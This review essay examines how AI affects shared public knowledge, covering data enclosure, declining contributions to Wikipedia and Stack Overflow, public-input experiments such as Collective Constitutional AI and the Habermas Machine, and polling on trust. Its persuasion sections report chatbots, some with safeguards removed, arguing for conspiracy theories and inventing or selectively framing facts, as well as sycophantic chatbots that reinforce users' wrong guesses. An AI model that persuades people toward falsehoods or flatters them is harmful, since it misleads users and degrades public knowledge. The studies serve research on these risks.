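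Vincent and Pham's *How we can understand, and react to, the complicated impacts of AI* updates the paradox of reuse to explain why AI models keep improving even though the public sources they are trained on may be weakening. It traces the idea to around 2015, when Google began showing answers from Wikipedia on its own results page without credit, which threatened to cut Wikipedia's traffic. Crediting the source was a fairly simple fix. Early chatbots brought the problem back by giving answers without links, and later ones restored some links. But links help only if people click them, and people who already have the answer may not.

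Models can keep improving because users now give data directly to AI companies. Most visitors to Stack Overflow only read, but a programmer who uses a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code, leaves a detailed record of a problem and its solution. Vincent and Pham think people may even be putting more effort into such work than before, though they offer no count. Companies keep these records in private collections, and the public benefits through cheap or free models. Vincent and Pham call this a "quasi-enclosure" because it helps many people for now, but the owners can raise the price or withdraw access at any time. AI is therefore less likely to run short of data soon, but the public becomes more dependent on a few companies.

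Wikipedia has lost far less than Stack Overflow. Its human page views fell by 8 per cent over a year, according to Wikimedia figures cited by PPC Land and by Vincent and Pham. Total visits rose because automated programs that collect pages more than replaced the missing readers, but these programs don't become editors or donors. A small group does most of the work on sites like Wikipedia, so a modest loss of readers doesn't necessarily reduce editing by the same amount.

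Comparing topics is more informative. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Lyu and colleagues as evidence that people read and write less on Wikipedia on topics where ChatGPT is a good substitute. This fits Huang and Siddarth's prediction that contributions would fall.

### Who keeps learning

The collapse model depends on the elasticity of effort, which, as Kallel and El Louadi stress, nobody has measured. Stack Overflow and Wikipedia data do not show it, since a count of posts measures how much people share rather than how much they learn. Kallel and El Louadi propose following teams that receive AI assistants at different times and counting the explanations and documentation each team makes public. They concede that this would still measure contributions rather than the effort behind them.

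Elasticity probably also varies a great deal. Doctors, lawyers and engineers can be sued or lose their licences and reputations, so they are unlikely to stop learning just because a machine gives good answers. People who learn something only to get through a task have less reason to continue. Acemoglu and colleagues note that compulsory medical training keeps effort above a minimum. The risk of collapse is therefore better judged field by field than for society as a whole.

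Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model learns for private gain. Real communities also include experienced people who look after knowledge for its own sake or because it is their job. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who in one theory of human evolution lived past their childbearing years and helped the young survive. In the simple equation, such people add a fixed amount each period, so even a small group of them would rule out a complete collapse. If *G* starts at 100 and would otherwise shrink by 2 per cent a period, adding 1 unit each period makes it settle at 50, and adding 2 keeps it at 100.

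However, the amount may not stay fixed. Experts start as beginners, so a generation that learns less will eventually produce fewer experts. Experts on Stack Overflow also cut their posting about as much as everyone else, which suggests experience alone doesn't keep people contributing.

### When AI makes the discoveries

The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi consider this its weakest assumption and cite AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are available to every biologist. Acemoglu and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection in an extension of the model, where AI produces "synthetic data" that add a constant amount of new information each period. General knowledge then never falls to zero, but more accurate personal advice still reduces it.

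That result holds the amount of machine-made knowledge fixed while the advice improves, but the same advances may also increase that knowledge. If it grows fast enough to outweigh the lost human effort, general knowledge rises, so the extension doesn't establish whether general knowledge would rise or fall.

The assumption that AI adds nothing is wrong, at least for mathematics. Acemoglu and colleagues named formal proof checking as an area where AI can produce something new, because a computer can verify the result. Their examples include a 2022 project in which AI discovered faster ways to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers used throughout science and computing.

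However, people may not understand a result just because it has been produced. This matters for the model, in which general knowledge is valuable because people use it to make sense of their own cases. Mathematicians can rely on a theorem as soon as it is proved, but they learn little from a long machine-written proof until someone works out the ideas in it.

That work requires people with years of training, so AI's discoveries will add to human understanding only as long as enough people choose to learn mathematics. Mathematical results are unusually easy to verify, because a computer can confirm that a proof is correct. No such check exists for most medical advice or news summaries, so people have to decide for themselves how far to trust them.

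## What experiments and surveys show about trust, persuasion and deliberation

Few people can check a chatbot's answers for themselves, so somebody has to do it for them. Huang and Siddarth proposed that AI companies and others form consortia to monitor generative AI's effects, audit models and set standards, much as the World Wide Web Consortium did for the early web. They also wanted companies to contribute high-quality data to the commons, and people who supply a model's data to own part of the model or have a say in running it.

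They preferred these ideas to more familiar remedies. They thought copyright was a weak remedy because most AI training is probably fair use, and strict licensing would help companies that already own large collections. Paying individuals for their data would be difficult because much of the public web has no traceable owner, and would not address the quality of what everyone reads.

### What became of the three proposals

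The consortia follow Ostrom's principle of monitoring. *Democracy and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's review of its work in 2025, describes how the project helped create the Independent AI Evaluators Forum, which sets operating standards for outside testers of AI. This is progress, but a tester who finds a fault can only publish it, whereas a guard on Ostrom's canals could go to a court. Huang and Siddarth also wanted someone to monitor the web itself, for example to track whether models were spreading misinformation, and testing models doesn't do that.

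Under the data proposal, companies could publish the datasets they train on, or deposit records of how people use their models with a public body. This resembles the rule in the Philippine *zanjeras* that members who farmed the land also had to work on its upkeep. Such sharing does not seem to have become normal practice. Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the best-known licences for sharing work freely, still lists it as a demand in *Sharing in the Age of AI*, where it calls on those who benefit most from the commons to contribute back.

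Giving data suppliers a say follows the principle that people who live under rules should help change them. This works best for a group with clear boundaries, such as artists who jointly train an image model and sell its output. The Collective Intelligence Project's closest example is Samiksha, a programme in India whose workers have written and judged more than 25,000 test questions in 11 languages. They earn wages for each task, which is fairer than no pay but doesn't give them a stake in the models.

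### Two trials of public input

In October 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project and Creative Commons held an "alignment assembly", a mixture of survey and discussion, on how Creative Commons should respond when companies train AI on openly licensed work. The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI and the Commons* groups the participants into three camps. "Moat Protectors" wanted Creative Commons to stick to its core mission and argue for non-commercial AI. "Oversight Maximalists" wanted it to act as a watchdog. "Equitable Benefit Seekers" wanted AI developers to ask permission before using traditional knowledge, and to share the benefits when open work feeds a proprietary model.

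Seven principles for regulators accompanied the assembly:

1. The law should leave people free to study existing works, including with machines.
2. Creators should have ways to state their preferences about AI training, but the law should go no further than a right to opt out.
3. Other laws should deal with privacy and the use of a person's likeness.
4. Communities should be able to grant or withdraw permission to use their traditional knowledge.
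5. Non-commercial training in the public interest should stay legal.
6. Everyone who contributed should share in the benefits.
7. Governments should invest in public computing and public training data.

The Collective Intelligence Project presents these principles as the result of the assembly. Open Future's *Alignment Assembly on AI and the Commons* (2024) says instead that about 30 activists and experts wrote the principles first and the assembly then reacted to them, which would mean the participants had a much smaller role. An online follow-up in February and March 2024 found broad support for the principles, but also a split between "Regulation Skeptics" and "Interventionists" that partly followed regional lines.

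The second trial used public input to train a model. In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic turned the popular ones into a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses during training to judge its own answers. About half of it overlapped with the constitution that Anthropic's staff had written. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues reported in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) that a model trained on the public's version showed less social bias than one trained on the company's, and did about as well in language and mathematics.

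So in one small American trial, public input did not make the model worse. But Anthropic still decided whether to use the result. The organisations are also closely linked. Huang is now a researcher at Anthropic, according to The UnPopulist's *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?*, and the Collective Intelligence Project lists Anthropic as a partner.

### The Habermas Machine

Voting on short statements lets thousands of people take part but leaves little room for reasoning. The political scientist James Fishkin calls this a trilemma, because a process can rarely include everyone, treat them equally and have them think hard about the issue. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to ease it with an AI mediator named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

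1. Members of a small group each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the software combines the predictions as if counting a ranked-choice election.
4. Members rank the leading drafts and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system revises the statement in light of the criticisms, and the members vote again.

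The original experiments, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56 per cent of cases, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. That is a modest lead, since 50 per cent would mean no preference. The AI had a larger advantage in speed, taking seconds while the human mediators took several minutes. Groups also ended up less divided, which did not happen when people only exchanged opinions. The results held in a further sample that matched the British population.

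The method of counting rankings can change which statement wins. Suppose three members rank three statements A, B, C, and two members rank them C, B, A. Under the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, A wins because a majority prefers it to each rival. Under a rule that protects the least satisfied member, B would win because nobody ranks it last. Tessler and colleagues regard the choice of method as a setting that designers can adjust. In their experiments, the first statements gave minority opinions roughly proportional weight, and the revised statements gave them more than proportional weight.

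Critics doubt that designers should be making such choices at all. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Palomo Hernández's argument that the target, the training data and the counting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for, and Volpe's point that Habermas himself did not think discussion should be organised to produce consensus. Clay Shirky, who studies social media, told a panel transcribed by The UnPopulist that AI for groups could simply hide disagreement under agreeable wording.

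A more basic limitation for the epistemic commons is that the experiments measured whether people endorsed a statement, and five people can endorse something false. The Habermas Machine may help a public decide what to do, but it is much less useful for finding out what is true.

Most of the real political uses the panel discussed involved simpler tools. During a recent race for governor of Tokyo, people sent in opinions through a messaging group, and software called Talk to the City sorted the opinions into clusters that candidates could read. California has gathered views on wildfire recovery in a similar way. But Polis, the voting website behind many such exercises, is about ten years old and still not widely used. One reason may be that AI reduces only the mediator's work. As *Habermolt* (2026) puts it, engagement "remains bounded by human attention", because participants still have to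 read, write and come back.

### Persuasion in both directions

Chatbots can change what people believe. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues had believers in conspiracy theories discuss them with a chatbot. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. These effects are unusually large for persuasion research. A follow-up, *Just the Facts* (2026), looked for the cause by varying the chatbot's instructions. Only telling it to persuade without facts and arguments weakened the effect substantially.

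A chatbot can also supply invented facts. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each person then talked to a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Chatbot | Arguing against the theory | Arguing for it |
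|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| GPT-4o, standard | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | −11.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 |

Truth had no consistent advantage when the chatbots were free to lie, and the standard safeguards on GPT-4o made almost no difference. Simply instructing the chatbot to be accurate, however, cut the effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory by roughly two-thirds, partly because the chatbot sometimes began listing facts and ended up arguing against the theory. How a company builds its model also matters a great deal. GPT-5.2, a fourth model in the last experiment, mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

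Even when instructed to be accurate, GPT-4o could mislead with individually correct facts by leaving out context or placing the facts side by side to suggest a false conclusion. This is an experimental example, rather than an anecdotal one, of what Schmachtenberger calls true but unrepresentative information.

Two other results are more encouraging. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. People were also more careful about what they would post than about what they believed. The share willing to post in favour of a theory fell by 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it, but rose by at most 9 points, depending on the model, after they heard the case for it. The posts were mock-ups, but if real behaviour is similar, false beliefs picked up from a chatbot may spread less readily than corrections.

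### Are more persuasive models less accurate?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of political persuasion by chatbots, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers also rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. Chatbots were most persuasive when they filled a conversation with facts, or claims that looked like facts. Telling a model to do this made it 27 per cent more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive.

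Accuracy fell with that instruction. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Training a model specifically to persuade also tended to make it less accurate. With the most persuasive combination of methods, about 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more convincing, so the persuasion should not be attributed to the falsehoods. Greater persuasiveness also doesn't always mean lower accuracy. Among models given the same additional training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. The trade-off comes mainly from pushing a model to make more claims than it can get right.

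This seems to conflict with the conspiracy experiments, where instructing the chatbot to be accurate made it much less convincing. The difference in topics probably explains this. There are plenty of true points to make on either side of an argument about taxes or housing, so inventing more adds little, but few true points support the claim that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft.

The experiment also weakens Huang and Siddarth's worry about propaganda tailored to each person. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than one point to its effect on opinions, whichever method the researchers used.

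### Trust in an agreeable machine

Most people who consult a chatbot aren't using one designed to spread propaganda. The Collective Intelligence Project and the UK's AI Security Institute found that chatbots improve people's political knowledge about as much as searching the internet does. The risk in ordinary use may be that chatbots agree with users too readily.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested this with 557 people and a classic puzzle. Solvers learn that 2, 4, 6 fits a hidden rule and must work it out by trying other examples. Many people guess something like "even numbers going up by two" and try only examples that fit the guess, so they never find out that the rule is broader. An ordinary chatbot left people about as stuck and overconfident as one told to flatter them, and a chatbot could do this without saying anything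 false. When the feedback came from an unbiased sample of examples that fit the real rule, people found the rule five times as often.

Surveys provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, 44.5 per cent of respondents felt more certain of their beliefs after using AI and 4.8 per cent felt less certain. Greater certainty is fine if the beliefs are right, but the survey could not measure whether they were.

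These figures come from Global Dialogues, a series of seven survey rounds in 2025 with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Its best-known finding is that "58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives", according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*. This is the project's paraphrase, and its summaries do not print the survey question. The wording matters because someone who barely trusts chatbots but doesn't trust politicians at all would also count towards the 58 per cent.

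The project's publications also give different figures for a stronger claim, that AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than their government representatives. *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 37 per cent agreed. The review of 2025 reports 58 per cent for nearly the same statement about local representatives, and counts six dialogues with over 10,000 participants. The two figures may come from different rounds, or somebody may have attached the trust figure to the wrong question. Until the project explains the difference, the 58 per cent is not reliable evidence of support for rule by AI.

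About 55 per cent trusted chatbots, but only about 34 per cent trusted the companies that make them. Many chatbot users evidently trust the answers without trusting the companies behind them. With a newspaper or a university, people can direct their trust or anger at an institution that answers for its mistakes.

### From one conversation to a whole society

Persuasion experiments measure effects on the people who take part. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, who talked to the AI for nine minutes on average, and doubt that many people would choose to have such conversations in daily life. Suppose a conversation shifts someone's opinion by 10 points and 40 per cent of the shift lasts a month, roughly what they found for GPT-4o. If one adult in twenty has such a conversation, the lasting shift in average opinion is 0.2 points. If every adult has one with the same assistant,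 and it pushes them all in the same direction, the figure is 4 points. Neither calculation allows for rival persuaders or for people becoming warier with experience.

Experiments are even worse at detecting harm to a shared resource. They compare people who use a chatbot with people who don't, but both groups live in the same society. If chatbots lead people to stop posting on a public forum, both groups lose the answers they would have found there, and the comparison shows no difference. Surveys have a similar limitation because respondents can't report what they would have known if chatbots didn't exist.

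In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) review the evidence on three ways AI could harm public knowledge: persuasion and manipulation, people handing over their thinking to AI, and feedback loops between people and AI. They think the three probably reinforce one another, and that feedback loops are already making ideas more alike. They also think AI could do more than any earlier tool to improve how people reason, but that this won't happen by default. Costello and Hackenburg are among the thirty authors, so the review isn't an independent check on their experiments.

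In *The Generative AI Paradox*, the computer scientist Emilio Ferrara (2026) argues that as convincing fakes become common, people may reasonably stop accepting digital evidence of any kind. This could harm society even if nobody fell for a fake. Suppose 100 genuine recordings of politicians taking bribes circulate along with 5 fakes. A viewer who can't tell them apart should be about 95 per cent confident in each. If the number of fakes rises to 100, that confidence should fall to 50 per cent, although the genuine recordings haven't changed. A guilty politician could then believably dismiss a real recording as a fake. Everyone else would have to spend more time and money establishing what happened, which Ferrara calls an "epistemic tax".

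The logic is sound, but his best-known case illustrates a different problem. In early 2024 an employee in Hong Kong transferred large sums after a video meeting in which the senior colleagues were fake. The employee trusted digital evidence too much, so the case shows that fakes can fool people in a serious setting. It doesn't show that people have begun to reject genuine recordings.

People can also judge a recording by its source instead of its appearance, which is how Simon and Altay think most people already judge news. Ferrara similarly recommends that institutions use reliable records of where a file came from and procedures that don't depend on recognising a face or voice. A bank that calls a manager back on a known number before moving money doesn't need to decide whether a video of the manager was real. Someone who films a crime and posts it anonymously has no such procedure, so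 unknown witnesses would be affected most if people discounted recordings.
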